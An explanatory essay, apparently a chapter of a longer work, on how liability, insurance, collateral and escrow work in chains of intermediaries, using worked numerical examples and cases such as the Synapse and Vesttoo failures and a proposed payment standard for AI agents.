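
Checking a whole chain is expensive, and much of the work is duplicated. If ten banks use the same cloud provider and each reviews its twenty subcontractors, they carry out 200 reviews of the same twenty firms. The provider has presumably reviewed them too, with better information. Regulators can reduce the waste by letting principals share audits or use the provider's findings, as the GDPR and DORA rules partly do. But if all ten banks rely on one report, they will all miss whatever its writer missed.

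A liability rule avoids some of this cost because it doesn't prescribe checks. The German contractor can inspect payrolls, demand a deposit from the bricklaying firm or accept the risk. The rule works only if the contractor can pay and money is an adequate remedy, which it wouldn't be for a leak of the clinic's records.

Withdrawal is a more serious problem. A retailer that must spend $2,000 a year checking a workshop will drop it if it brings in only $1,500 of profit, even if the workshop treats its staff well. The retailer can spread the cost of checking a large supplier over more orders, so the smallest suppliers are the most likely to lose the work. Banks may also withdraw. Hiriart and Martimort cite Boyer and Laffont's argument that greater liability for financiers can stop socially valuable projects from getting funds.

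Defenders of the third view can reply that some withdrawal is desirable. If the chemical company can't make a profit once it pays for spills, its earlier profit came at its neighbours' expense. This is a good reply when the principal leaves because of the harm, but it does little to justify the harmless workshop losing its customer because of the cost of proving that it is harmless. Checks that vary with the risk, as under the amended due diligence directive, would help that workshop more than a uniform questionnaire.

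Principals can also stop supervising while keeping the business. In 1990, a US appeals court suggested that a lender could be liable under CERCLA if it was involved enough in a borrower's management to influence how the borrower handled its waste. The judges expected banks to investigate their borrowers and charge more to those that handled waste badly. But a bank could also avoid liability by involving itself less in its borrowers' management, and in 1996 Congress replaced the test with one based on actual participation in management. A rule that applied regardless of involvement, like the one for companies that arrange disposal, would not give principals this reason to reduce their supervision.

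This rule would still give the principal a reason to make somebody else the first principal. The chemical company could set up a subsidiary with $10,000 in the bank and have it sign the haulage contracts. Hiriart and Martimort list cashless subsidiaries as one way principals hide their wealth, and Tirole has analysed extended liability when the guarantors may themselves be judgment-proof. If liability stopped at the subsidiary, the neighbours could sue two defendants with combined assets of $60,000, including the truck.

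## Whether the intermediary can pay when the work fails

Xavier's promise to cover a lost gem is worth only what he can pay, including anything he collects from Bob. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, calculated how much firms that owe one another money would actually pay if some of them ran short. In a network of banks, every payment can depend on every other, so they had to solve for all the payments at once. A delegation chain is simpler because compensation moves only upwards, so we can start with what Bob can pay.

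### How a shortfall moves up the chain

Suppose that Bob loses the $1,000 gem. He owes Xavier $1,000, Xavier owes Alice $1,000, and neither has any other debts. Bob has $200 and Xavier has $500. Each pays the full loss if he can, and otherwise everything he has:

payment = the smaller of (the loss) and (own assets + amount collected from below)

Bob hands over his $200. Xavier adds his own $500 and gives Alice $700, which leaves her $300 short.

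| | Own assets | Collects | Pays | Loses | Expected loss at a 2% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | $200 | none | $200 | $200 | $4 |
| Xavier | $500 | $200 | $700 | $500 | $10 |
| Alice | not needed | $700 | none | $300 | $6 |
| Total | | | | $1,000 | $20 |

The $20 is the gross exposure on the gem, and the three expected losses are the net exposures that make it up.

To get a general formula, call the loss L, Bob's assets b and Xavier's assets x. If b is at least L, Bob pays in full and Xavier can pass the whole amount to Alice. If b is less than L, Bob pays b, and Xavier pays the smaller of L and x + b. In both cases Alice receives the smaller of L and x + b, so:

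Alice's loss = L − (x + b), or zero if x + b is at least L

Each additional intermediary adds its assets to the sum, so the principal loses whatever part of L exceeds the combined assets of everyone below her.

Because of privity, Alice can't sue Bob for breach of contract, but his $200 still reaches her through Xavier. It doesn't matter to her which of them has the $500. If she had hired Bob directly, she would have lost $800, so Xavier's money helps her even if he adds nothing else. If Xavier had no money, she would be no better or worse off than with Bob alone.

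### Other creditors, bankruptcy costs and disputes

Suppose Xavier also owes his landlord $1,000. In Eisenberg and Noe's model, an insolvent firm pays its creditors in proportion to what it owes them, so Alice and the landlord get $350 each and Alice loses $650. Even if Bob paid the full $1,000, Xavier would have $1,500 for debts of $2,000, and Alice would lose $250.

Insolvency also wastes money. *Failure and Rescue in an Interbank Network* (Rogers and Veraart, 2013) extends the model to include bankruptcy costs, such as legal fees and hurried sales. Suppose that bankruptcy uses up 20% of a person's assets and that Xavier no longer owes any rent. Bob's $200 shrinks to $160 before it reaches Xavier. Xavier then has $660, which shrinks to $528 before it reaches Alice. She now loses $472, and the three of them lose a total of $1,172, which is more than the gem's $1,000 value.

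These costs make small shortfalls expensive. If Xavier had $840 of his own, he could add it to Bob's $160 and pay Alice in full. With $839 he would be a dollar short, and if that made him bankrupt, Alice would lose $201. If she forgave the shortfall, she would lose only $1. Rogers and Veraart find that bankruptcy costs can similarly give solvent banks a reason to rescue a failing one, which they wouldn't have in the original model.

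The model also assumes that nobody disputes the debts. Bob might say that the parcel was empty when Xavier gave it to him. If Xavier has a one in four chance of being unable to prove otherwise, Alice's average loss rises from $300 to $350, before legal costs. If suing Xavier would cost her $400, she would still gain $300 by claiming his $700, but she wouldn't sue if he and Bob had only $300 between them.

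### When ten jobs fail together

Alice might check that Xavier has $500 and still badly overestimate what he can pay her. Suppose he takes on ten $1,000 gems for ten owners, including Alice, and gives each gem to a different Bob. All the Bobs take the same road, which floods, and the gems are lost. Each Bob pays $200, but Xavier's $500 comes to only $50 per gem, so Alice receives $250 and loses $750.

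If the ten jobs always fail together, and do so 2% of the time, Alice's expected loss is $15. If they fail independently, her expected loss is about $6.85, slightly above the $6 for a single job because she occasionally has to share Xavier's money with another owner.

| Expected loss on all ten jobs | Independent failures | Failures together |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Bobs | $40 | $40 |
| Xavier | $91 | $10 |
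| Ten owners | $69 | $150 |
| Total | $200 | $200 |

The common cause doesn't change the total expected loss, but it moves $81 of it from Xavier to the owners. Xavier can lose his $500 only once. He has an 18% chance of losing it if the jobs fail independently, because one failure is enough, but a 2% chance if they all fail together. An intermediary with little money therefore has a reason to prefer the single road, apart from the saving on petrol.

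### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a guard would cost $9 a delivery and cut the chance of losing the gem from 2% to 0.5%. The guard would reduce the expected loss by $15, so the three together should want one. But Bob would save only $3, Xavier $7.50 and Alice $4.50, so none of them would pay the $9 alone. They could share the cost, although Alice would want a way to check that the guard turned up.

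Shavell (1986) analysed this more generally in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. People who can't pay for all the harm they might do, like the haulier with one truck, take too little care. They may also accept dangerous jobs that would be unprofitable if they had to cover the whole loss.

A rule that makes people pay only for carelessness can reduce the problem. If hiring the guard freed Xavier from liability, he would spend the $9 to avoid the full $10 he otherwise expects to lose. But if the gem went missing anyway, Alice would have no claim on him. And if Xavier had assets of $400 instead of $500, he would expect to lose only $8 without the guard, so he wouldn't spend $9 on one even under this rule.

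Judgment-proof people also have little reason to buy insurance. After collecting Bob's $200, Xavier would still need $800 to pay Alice in full, so a policy would cost at least $16 (2% of $800). Without a policy, he expects to lose $10. The other $6 of the premium would cover losses that Alice would otherwise bear. Xavier might still buy the policy if he were frightened of losing everything he owned. But if he owned only $50, he would be spending $16 to remove an expected loss of $1. So the people whose customers most need them to be insured are the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily, which is an argument for making it compulsory.

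### What each remedy changes

Many trades have ways of dealing with people who might not be able to pay. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists several: builders provide performance bonds, doctors and lawyers carry liability insurance, and online marketplaces hold the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. These arrangements have quite different effects when applied to Alice's chain.

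| Remedy | What it changes | Alice's loss if the gem goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $300 |
| Insurance for the full loss | Adds the insurer's money | None, if the insurer pays |
| Surety bond for the full loss | Adds a guarantor's money, but Xavier still owes the debt | None, if the guarantor pays |
| Xavier's $500 as collateral | Reserves money he already has | $300 |
| Alice's fee in escrow | Lets her keep the fee if the job fails | $300 |
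| A limit of $700 on what she sends | Reduces the amount at stake | None on a $700 gem |

In *Delegation Accounting*, Carol charges a $40 premium, $10 more than the expected loss she covers. For the extra $10, Alice reduces her worst-case loss from $1,000 to the $90 she spends on Bob and Carol. This is good value if losing $1,000 would ruin her, but Gooen assumes Carol always pays. If Carol failed to pay one valid claim in twenty, Alice would still have an expected loss of $1.50 from unpaid claims and a small chance of losing $1,000.

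The policy is also poor value if Xavier and Bob can already pay for most of the loss. With $700 available from them and a 2% chance of failure, Alice's expected loss is only $6. She should look for cover for the missing $300 instead of paying $40 to insure the whole gem.

A surety bond works like insurance for Alice but not for Xavier. Gooen's *Fidelity Insurance* explains that the guarantor pays first and then recovers the money from the person who failed. Because Xavier still owes the debt, the bond protects Alice without giving him a new reason to be careless. But the guarantor can't recover more than Xavier has, so it will want to inspect his finances first. If it doesn't like them, it may charge a lot or refuse, which would be useful information for Alice.

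Gooen also uses "bond" for a deposit. Carol takes 25% off Alice's premium for covering the office if Bob puts up $2,000, because he would then lose more by stealing a $1,000 gem than the gem is worth. But if Bob has only $200, he can't put up the deposit. The requirement would mostly protect Alice by making her hire somebody else, and it would exclude honest couriers with no savings as well as thieves.

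Collateral adds no money to the chain, so it makes no difference in the simplest version of the model, but it helps Alice if Xavier has other creditors. Suppose he owes the landlord $1,000 again but has set aside his $500 for Alice. She takes that first and then shares Bob's $200 with the landlord, in proportion to what Xavier still owes each of them. Her loss falls from $650 to $433, while the landlord's rises from $650 to $867. Collateral also stops Xavier from promising the same $500 to ten owners. If each of them demands a separate $500, he needs $5,000 to take all ten jobs, and with only $500 he has to turn away nine.

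Escrow protects only the fee. If Alice leaves Xavier's $100 fee with a third party until the gem arrives, she gets it back if he fails, but nothing toward replacing the gem. Escrow works well for jobs like writing a report, where a customer who receives nothing has usually lost little except the fee.

Limiting the value of each job is the cheapest remedy because nobody has to lock up money or charge a premium, but it blocks some good business, as in a credit network. A cap on an insurance policy has the opposite effect, because the customer bears any loss above the cap. *The Insurer's Dilemma*, also part of Gooen's framework, gives the example of an $800,000 loss under a policy that pays at most $500,000, where the customer must cover the other $300,000.

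### Escrow and underwriting for AI agents

An AI agent may have no money of its own, so its customers need someone else to cover their losses if the work fails. Hua and colleagues propose a set of payment rules for this, called the Agentic Risk Standard. When the customer risks only the fee, escrow is enough. When the agent has to handle the customer's money before anyone can check the result, an underwriter can agree to cover the loss in return for a premium, and can require the agent's provider to post collateral.

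In their example, Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. He agrees to a $2 fee, which goes into escrow. The underwriter asks Andy for a $0.20 premium and the agent for $1 in collateral. If the agent fails in a way the policy covers, Andy gets back his fee and can claim his loss up to the policy's limit. If the agent refuses to post the collateral, Andy can cancel or accept the whole risk himself. The prices are only meant to illustrate the steps and are high for changing $10.

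Hua and colleagues also simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. In one set of runs, the underwriter knew the exact risk of every job. When it charged only its expected loss, customers bought cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost $1,412. When it added 10% to the premium, it made a profit of $3,419. When it doubled the premium, customers covered only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

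Hua and colleagues conclude that underwriters have to charge more than the expected loss. A single run is weak evidence for this, but the conclusion is sensible. An underwriter that charges only the expected loss breaks even on average, so without reserves it can go broke through ordinary bad luck.

The results are more worrying when the underwriter misjudges risk. When it recognised none of the danger, it estimated the risk at zero and charged nothing, so customers chose cover for 82% of jobs. The underwriter ended with a deficit of $67,483. The simulation treated every covered customer as fully paid, although real customers could have collected only what the underwriter had. The largest reduction in losses that Hua and colleagues report, 91%, comes from runs in which the underwriter underestimated the risk.

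In the simulation, jobs also fail independently of one another, and no agent hires another agent. Real agents often share the same underlying model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims in a day. The underwriter would then be in Xavier's position after the flood.

### Collateral that did not exist

Vesttoo, an Israeli company, arranged reinsurance, in which investors took on part of the risk that insurance companies had accepted from their customers. An insurer needs to know that its reinsurers can pay after a hurricane, so many of Vesttoo's deals included a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay on demand. In July 2023, insurers learned that some of these letters were fake, including ones in the name of China Construction Bank. Vesttoo filed for bankruptcy in the United States the next month.

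The insurers still owed their own customers the full amount of any claim. They had counted the letters of credit as money below them in the chain, but there was no money behind the letters. Porch Group, an American company whose insurance subsidiary had bought reinsurance through Vesttoo, seized about $48 million in cash from a trust account set up for its deal, although the letter of credit was fake.

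Before relying on collateral, a principal needs to confirm it with whoever is supposed to hold or guarantee it, using contact details that didn't come from the intermediary. This is tedious, and in a deal with several brokers and banks, everyone can assume someone else has done it.

### The collapse of Synapse

In 2024, an intermediary called Synapse failed, and tens of thousands of people lost access to their savings. Many had probably never heard of it. According to Fortune (2025), Sankaet Pathak started Synapse in 2014 as a college student. It connected financial apps, which weren't banks, with insured banks that could hold their customers' money:

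Customer → app → Synapse → partner banks

American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims* names three of the apps: Yotta, which offered savings accounts; Juno, which sold crypto investments; and Copper, which served teenagers. The banks included Evolve, Lineage and AMG National Trust. *Synapse Financial Technologies Bankruptcy Lawsuit* explains that they kept some of the money in pooled accounts, where one balance belonged to many people. A bank needed reliable records from Synapse to find out how much of it belonged to each customer.

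Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. In May, Fortune (2024) reported that Synapse's shutdown had frozen the accounts of tens of thousands of businesses and consumers. CeFPro's *CFPB hunts missing $90M in Synapse collapse fallout* (2025) reports that $265 million was frozen and more than 100,000 customers were affected. The bankruptcy court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the federal agency that insures bank deposits, as trustee.

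She found that one customer's money might be at several banks and that Synapse's records didn't match the actual cash movements. PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report* adds that Synapse had made large transfers between banks before the bankruptcy without clearly assigning them to particular customers or apps. The banks also seemed to have much less money than Synapse's records showed.

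Nobody has settled how much was missing. Mikula (2025) collected the competing figures in *CFPB Allocates $46 Million To Synapse/Evolve Victims In First-Ever Fintech Bailout*.

| Source of the estimate | Amount missing |
|---|---|
| Early court filings ($265 million owed, $219 million held) | $46 million |
| The trustee | $65 million to $95 million |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator | $60 million to $90 million |
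| Finra, which regulates brokers | About $92 million at one bank, apparently Evolve |

Synapse couldn't cover the gap, though it was one of several parties a customer might reasonably have expected to do so. Todd Baker of Columbia University told American Banker that the company had no money left even to continue searching for the missing funds, and that customers would probably get nothing from the bankruptcy (*CFPB to hold Synapse responsible for missing customer funds*).

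Federal deposit insurance didn't help either, because it pays when an insured bank fails, and Synapse, the company that failed here, wasn't a bank. Yotta had told customers that their money was "FDIC insured" and that they couldn't lose it. California's financial regulator, the DFPI, found that in October 2023 Yotta moved their accounts to a Synapse brokerage that didn't provide this insurance, even though Yotta had serious concerns about Synapse. Yotta must pay a $1 million penalty. Even if the whole penalty went to its 18,000 customers in California, each would get only about $56.

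Only the banks were left, and they were still open, so the main difficulty was proving who held the money. Evolve hired consultants to match the records and had started paying customers by November 2024, according to Evolve Bank & Trust's *Update on Ledger Reconciliation and Release of End User Funds* (2024). But it paid out only the money it acknowledged holding. Pathak blames the gap on technical problems and on the departure of a large client, Mercury, from Synapse's system, and says the missing money was at Evolve. American Banker's *Synapse bankruptcy dismissed, CFPB may start paying victims* reports that Lineage, AMG and another partner, American, have accused Evolve of failing to provide records, and that Yotta has accused it of running a Ponzi scheme. These are allegations, and the lawsuits were still in progress when the court dismissed the bankruptcy case.

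Checking Evolve's accounts wouldn't have warned a customer. Mikula obtained Evolve's audit opinions for 2021 to 2024, and all four were clean. Yet in November 2022, Evolve and Synapse staff had discussed by email differences of hundreds of millions of dollars between their records. Baker told Mikula that ordinary audits aren't designed to catch this kind of risk.

In the meantime, the customers bore the loss. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Payments to Synapse Victims Clouded by Questions Over Fund* (2025) describes David Schulzinger, who put about $53,000 into Yotta during his wife's health emergency and then couldn't withdraw it. The CFPB's complaint, which Mondaq quotes, mentions people who couldn't pay for food, rent or hospital bills. Even customers who got all their money back went weeks or months without it.

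The CFPB found a way to pay the customers from outside the chain. It runs a fund that collects fines from companies that break consumer finance law, and it can use one company's fine to compensate another company's victims. To use the fund, it needed a penalty against Synapse, so in August 2025 it sued the bankrupt company and agreed to a fine of $1. The *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California, 2025) defines each customer's loss as the balance on 17 May 2024 minus whatever the banks had paid, plus interest.

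On 28 November 2025, the CFPB set aside $46,248,291 from its Civil Penalty Fund for Synapse's customers. It didn't explain the figure, which is close to the $46 million gap in the early court filings. Mikula thinks this may be a coincidence, and the amount may instead reflect how much money the fund had. The CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund and Bureau-Administered Redress Annual Report* (2026) shows that the fund had $47.3 million available at the end of September, so the allocation used about 98% of it.

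Under the fund's rules, any money left after paying the most recent cases should go to earlier victims. Customers of Lexington Law, a credit-repair firm, still had $694 million in uncompensated losses that May, but the CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund* lists nothing for them in November. The Synapse award may therefore have been all the fund could afford. If the CFPB's estimate of the gap is right, Synapse's customers are still short by between $14 million and $44 million, before interest.

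By July 2026, the CFPB's list showed no further money for Synapse's customers. Mikula calculated that the CFPB's earlier cases took an average of 682 days from final judgment to first payment. At that pace, the customers would start receiving money in July 2027, although he thinks it could happen sooner. On 31 July 2026, PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* reported that Lineage had reached a settlement with its federal regulator.

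## Whether bearing the risk makes an intermediary careful

Synapse's customers needed an intermediary that kept accurate records far more than they needed a compensation fund. People who would leave the risk with the intermediary mainly hope that it will then prevent failures as well as pay for them.

Suppose Xavier can send Alice's $1,000 gem with either of two couriers, neither of whom has any money. One charges $50 and loses 3% of gems, and the other charges $60 and loses 1%. If the gem is lost, Xavier has to compensate Alice, up to whatever money he has.

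| What Xavier can pay | Cheap courier, fee plus expected loss | Careful courier, fee plus expected loss | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $80 | $70 | Careful |
| $500 | $65 | $65 | Either |
| $400 | $62 | $64 | Cheap |

If Xavier can pay in full, Alice gets the careful courier without knowing that either man exists. But if he has less than $500 to lose, he is judgment-proof enough to prefer the cheap courier.

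Xavier also has to find out which couriers are reliable, by checking references or occasionally riding along. Alice can't see whether he does this, and if she has to check on him, she might as well check on Bob directly.

### Why depositors don't inspect a bank's loans

Savers have the same problem with banks. *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1996) asks why savers lend to a bank that lends to businesses, instead of lending to the businesses directly. The article simplifies a model Diamond published in 1984. The savers are the principals, the bank is the intermediary and the business is the performer.

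A business needs $1 million, and 10,000 savers have $100 each. The business's project has an 80% chance of returning $1.4 million and otherwise will return $1 million, but only the owner will see which. If the savers ask for a share of the profits, he will report that there were none. They can instead demand a fixed repayment and close the business if he pays less. Diamond assumes that a closed business is worth nothing to anybody, so the savers benefit only from the threat of closing it.

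They want an average return of 5%, so the owner has to promise $1,312,500, which he can pay 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, they close a business worth $1 million, which wastes $200,000 on average.

Somebody who had inspected the business could avoid the waste by accepting $1 million when the owner really had no more. One inspection costs only $200, but 10,000 savers inspecting separately would spend $2 million. They would rather send one banker, but he might skip the inspection, or keep the money and blame the business. So they have him promise a fixed amount, as they would have done with the owner, and they close the bank if he pays less.

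This achieves nothing if the bank makes only one loan. The banker has promised his depositors more than $1 million, so he can't pay them when the business returns only $1 million. They close the bank 20% of the time, as often as they would have closed the business.

With two loans whose results are independent, he promises depositors $2,187,500 for their $2 million and charges each business $1,188,750. If one business pays in full and the other can pay only $1 million, he collects $2,188,750 and has $1,250 left after paying depositors. He fails only if both projects do badly, which happens 4% of the time, and the average waste falls from $200,000 a loan to $40,000.

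The $1,250 also gives the banker a reason to inspect the businesses. Without inspections, he would have had to close the weaker one, and his bank would have failed too. Exactly one business does badly 32% of the time, so inspecting is worth an average of $400 to him (32% of $1,250), which is the same as the cost of inspecting both.

With only two loans, the intermediary can cover a bad one only by charging a lot for the good one, and he expects to keep $122,000. As he adds more independent loans, his chance of failing shrinks towards zero, and so does the profit he needs as a reason to inspect. Competition would then bring the average cost of borrowing down to 5.02%, including 0.02 percentage points for inspections.

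Diamond's condition for using an intermediary is:

cost of one inspection + cost of controlling the banker ≤ the smaller of (waste avoided) and (number of savers × cost of one inspection)

Here the savers should use a banker if controlling him costs less than $199,800 a loan. A one-loan bank fails this test because the closures alone cost $200,000. By the same formula, Alice has less reason to use an intermediary, because she is one principal rather than 10,000. If she could watch Bob as cheaply as Xavier can, she would gain nothing by paying Xavier to do it.

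### What a shared slump does to the banker

The benefit of making many loans depends on their going bad at different times, and Diamond says that assuming full independence is too strong. Suppose a slump hits every business in town one year in ten, and in the other nine years each project does badly 11.1% of the time, independently of the rest. Each loan still goes bad 20% of the time overall.

| Chance that every loan goes bad | Independent loans | With the slump |
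|---|---|---|
| One loan | 20% | 20% |
| Two loans | 4% | 11.1% |
| Ten loans | One in ten million | 10% |

If every loan goes bad, the bank fails, because it has promised its depositors more than $1 million per loan. Even with a thousand loans, its chance of failure would still be at least 10%.

The slump also weakens the banker's motive to inspect loans. He profits from inspecting only if the bank survives, and in a slump it fails however carefully he has inspected. If all the loans always went bad together, inspecting would never earn him anything, so he would not do it.

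Diamond concludes that banks should get rid of risks they can't influence, such as changes in general interest rates, and keep those their own inspections can reduce. He also argues that the old American restrictions on interstate banking made banks riskier by keeping their loans too similar.

This suggests that Xavier should pay for losses caused by careless couriers, while Carol, the insurer, pays for losses caused by floods. But Xavier chooses the road, and as we saw, an intermediary with little money may prefer to send ten couriers down the same one. Flood insurance would make this more attractive, so Carol would have to limit how many gems could travel together.

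### Selling the job to Xavier

An intermediary can also cost the principal money by haggling. *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (Mookherjee 2006) surveys the theory of contracts with three or more levels. Most of the models are about performers who hide their costs rather than careless ones. They explain what a principal has to pay and whether the work gets done, which affects care only indirectly.

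Suppose having a parcel delivered to a distant town is worth $220 to Alice. The trip costs Bob $40 if he is going there anyway and $80 if he isn't. The two are equally likely, and only Bob knows which is true. Alice offers him $80, which he always accepts, leaving her with a gain of $140. An offer of $40 would gain her only $90 on average, because he would accept it half the time.

Now she hires Xavier, who knows no more than she does about Bob's plans, and promises him $80 to pass on when the parcel arrives. Xavier can choose to offer Bob only $40 and keep the other $40 if Bob accepts. If Bob refuses, the parcel stays where it is, but Xavier loses nothing.

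Alice can stop this by adding a $40 bonus for a completed delivery. Xavier then gets $40 for certain if he offers Bob the full $80, or an even chance of $80 if he gambles. These are equal on average, so a slightly larger bonus leads him to offer the full $80. But the $40 bonus reduces Alice's gain from $140 to $100.

Alice could do better by selling Xavier the job, so that he bears the whole risk and has a reason to be careful with her parcel. Xavier pays her $140 in advance, and she pays him $220 when the parcel arrives. If he offers Bob $80, he breaks even. If he offers $40, he has an even chance of receiving $180 after paying Bob, so he expects to lose $50 of the $140 he paid Alice. Apart from a few dollars for Xavier's trouble, Alice is as well off as when she dealt with Bob herself.

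The general result is similar. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, found that a principal can completely remove the extra cost of delegating if she has enough information about each party's contribution and signs the contracts in the right order. According to Mookherjee, delegating to a supplier who does part of the work himself is as good as contracting directly under these conditions:

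- The principal can see either how much the intermediary produces himself or what he pays the subcontractor.
- She signs with the intermediary before he talks to the subcontractor.
- The intermediary doesn't mind risk, and can pay if things go badly.

If she signs early with an intermediary who can pay, she can charge him in advance for whatever he will later gain by knowing more than she does. She needs to see how he divides the work, because he earns more from parcels he carries himself and so will pass too few to Bob. She can correct this by paying extra for each parcel Bob carries. If neither man's work can replace the other's, say because Xavier drives only to the border and Bob only from it, Xavier has no reason to keep parcels from Bob, and she doesn't need to see how he divides the work.

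Paying extra for Bob's parcels means that Xavier and Bob can agree to exaggerate the cost of Bob's work and share the difference. Mookherjee acknowledges that these payment schemes are vulnerable to collusion, and adds that it may be hard to stop Xavier from ringing Bob before he signs.

Mookherjee and Reichelstein extended the result to chains with many levels, provided that the conditions hold and the chain is organised in the same way as the work. But Mookherjee thinks the result suits procurement from a large contractor with ample funds better than it suits a company's middle managers, who usually can't buy their jobs from their employer.

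### When Xavier has no money to put down

If Xavier doesn't have $140, Alice is back to paying the bonus. McAfee and McMillan (1995) argue in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* that private information makes a hierarchy more expensive the further the person who has it is from the person who decides. In their model, as Mookherjee describes it, the intermediary has limited liability and no special knowledge of the performer's costs, but he still profits because the performer and the principal don't talk to each other.

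The parcel example shows how the cost can grow. Suppose Alice puts another manager, Yolanda, above Xavier. Neither manager has any money, and nobody can see the deals made lower down. To get every parcel delivered, Xavier needs $120: $80 for Bob and a $40 bonus for himself. Yolanda could instead give him $40 and keep $80 whenever Bob happened to be going that way, so she needs an $80 bonus not to do this.

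| Managers | Total bonuses | Alice's gain if every parcel goes | Alice's gain if only cheap trips go |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | $140 | $90 |
| One | $40 | $100 | $90 |
| Two | $120 | $20 | $90 |

With two managers, Alice does better to budget $40, even though half of her parcels then go undelivered. Each undelivered parcel wastes $140, since the trip was worth $220 and would have cost Bob $80. A third manager would need a bonus of $160. McAfee and McMillan conclude that a firm with a long hierarchy may be unable to survive in a competitive industry, because hierarchies need this kind of profit to function.

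Gick (2016), in *A Theory of Delegated Contracting*, notes that McAfee and McMillan find extra distortions with every added layer, except in one special case. In Gick's model, the performer's cost can fall anywhere within a range, and the principal does best by refusing to deal with the most expensive performers, without cutting the output of the others any further. Alice does much the same when she gives up on the $80 trips.

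### A cautious intermediary

The gamble with Bob's pay comes from Faure-Grimaud and Martimort's *On some agency costs of intermediated contracting* (2001). They show that an intermediary who produces nothing can still profit if the performer has private information and the principal doesn't directly control the subcontract. That profit rises with what the performer gains from the information, but at a decreasing rate.

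So far Xavier has cared only about averages. Suppose instead that he is cautious, and values $22 for certain as much as an even chance of $62. A bonus of $22 is then enough to stop him gambling, because gambling would give him an even chance of $62, made up of the bonus and the $40 he kept from Bob. In *Optimal Auditing Under Intermediated Contracting*, Gick (2004) restates Faure-Grimaud and Martimort's model and confirms that a more cautious intermediary is cheaper to control.

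Mookherjee describes the same model rather differently, with the intermediary's dislike of risk as a source of the cost. The two accounts may be compatible, because caution could plausibly make Xavier both less likely to gamble with Bob's pay and less willing to buy the job. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that no courier can get through to the town. If Xavier bought the job from Alice for $126, he would make $14 nine times out of ten and lose $126 the other time, so he would break even on average. He would accept that price if he didn't mind risk, but would want a discount if he were cautious.

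Alice can also check what Xavier paid Bob. Gick shows that she needs to check only when the result looks good, because if Xavier gambled and lost, there is no delivery and he has no money to hide. If her checks caught half of his successful gambles and she took back the $40 each time, a $20 bonus would be enough if Xavier cared only about his average payoff. The checks are worth making if they cost her less than the $20 she saves on each delivery.

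Under the scheme in Gick's later paper, an intermediary caught cheating also loses the bonus. Under that rule, Xavier's bonus could fall to about $13. For a principal whose intermediary has no savings to forfeit, the most practical advice may be to pay him enough that he has a good job to lose if he is caught.

### Deciding what Xavier may offer

Alice could avoid the bonus if she could forbid Xavier to offer Bob less than $80. In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2025) study a principal who can't talk to the performer but can restrict which contracts the intermediary may offer. Once the intermediary has made an offer, the performer's choice alone determines the outcome.

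They prove that the principal can achieve anything she could achieve by dealing with both parties directly, as long as the performer would still accept, and still choose honestly, after learning everything the intermediary knows. This condition can be expensive. Suppose a trip always costs Bob $50. If Alice dealt with him directly, she might get him to agree in advance to $100 when Xavier reported good conditions and $20 when he reported bad ones, since that could be a fair deal on average. If the offer comes from Xavier after he has seen the conditions, Bob will refuse the $20, because each offer has to be worth accepting by itself.

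In one application, the condition costs the seller nothing. She can earn as much by selling through a dealer as she would from the best possible auction between the dealer and the final buyer, if she ties the dealer's resale price to the wholesale price and promises to take back unsold goods. Without that promise, a dealer who has little use for the goods himself may refuse to buy them, so the seller does better here by taking on some of the dealer's risk.

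The method fails when the intermediary and the other party own something together and the aim is to give it to whichever of them values it more. An intermediary who values it little would almost always have to sell his share, at a price so low that he would rather not take part. If split ownership is itself wasteful, a sale may be possible, depending on which partner runs it. Where one partner is the better choice, Thereze and Vaidya find that it is the one with the smaller share, so the person with the most at stake does not always make the best intermediary.

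Instead of giving Xavier authority, Alice could pay him for advice and sign the contract with Bob herself. Mookherjee explains that in the standard models this is never worse than delegating and is generally better. But those models assume that talking to everyone takes no time or money, and that Xavier and Bob never collude to mislead Alice. She can't assume the first if she has 500 suppliers, and she shouldn't assume the second if Xavier and Bob are friends.

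### What is left for the person doing the work

Although these models are mostly about price, price can affect safety. Suppose a client pays $1,000 for a dangerous repair, and every intermediary keeps 20% of what it receives. With n intermediaries, the performer gets:

pay = $1,000 × 0.8^n

Suppose also that the work costs the performer $450 with proper equipment and enough time, and $350 without.

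| Intermediaries | Performer receives | Left after safe work | Left after unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $550 | $650 |
| One | $800 | $350 | $450 |
| Two | $640 | $190 | $290 |
| Three | $512 | $62 | $162 |
| Four | $410 | −$40 | $60 |

With four intermediaries, the performer can't do the job safely without losing money. Firms that insist on working safely will turn the job down, so the client will get a firm that is willing to work unsafely.

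Safety may suffer before the performer's pay becomes too low to cover safe work. A shortcut saves him $100 however long the chain is, so good pay helps mainly by giving him something to lose. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will notice a shortcut and cancel his next ten jobs. With two intermediaries, he would lose $1,900 of future profit. The expected cost is $190, which is more than the shortcut saves, so he works safely. With three, he would lose only $620, an expected cost of $62, so he takes the shortcut even though he could afford to work safely.

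Liability could correct this if it fell on somebody with money. Suppose unsafe work raises the chance of a $50,000 accident from 0.1% to 0.5%, which adds $200 to the expected damage. In the longest chain, the last intermediary could prevent this increase by paying the performer another $40 and spending $60 to check the equipment. That $100 is well spent if the intermediary is liable for accidents and can afford to pay for them. If it has less than $25,000 to lose, it would save less than $100 and so wouldn't spend the money. The client at the top may have plenty of money, but five contracts separate it from the performer.

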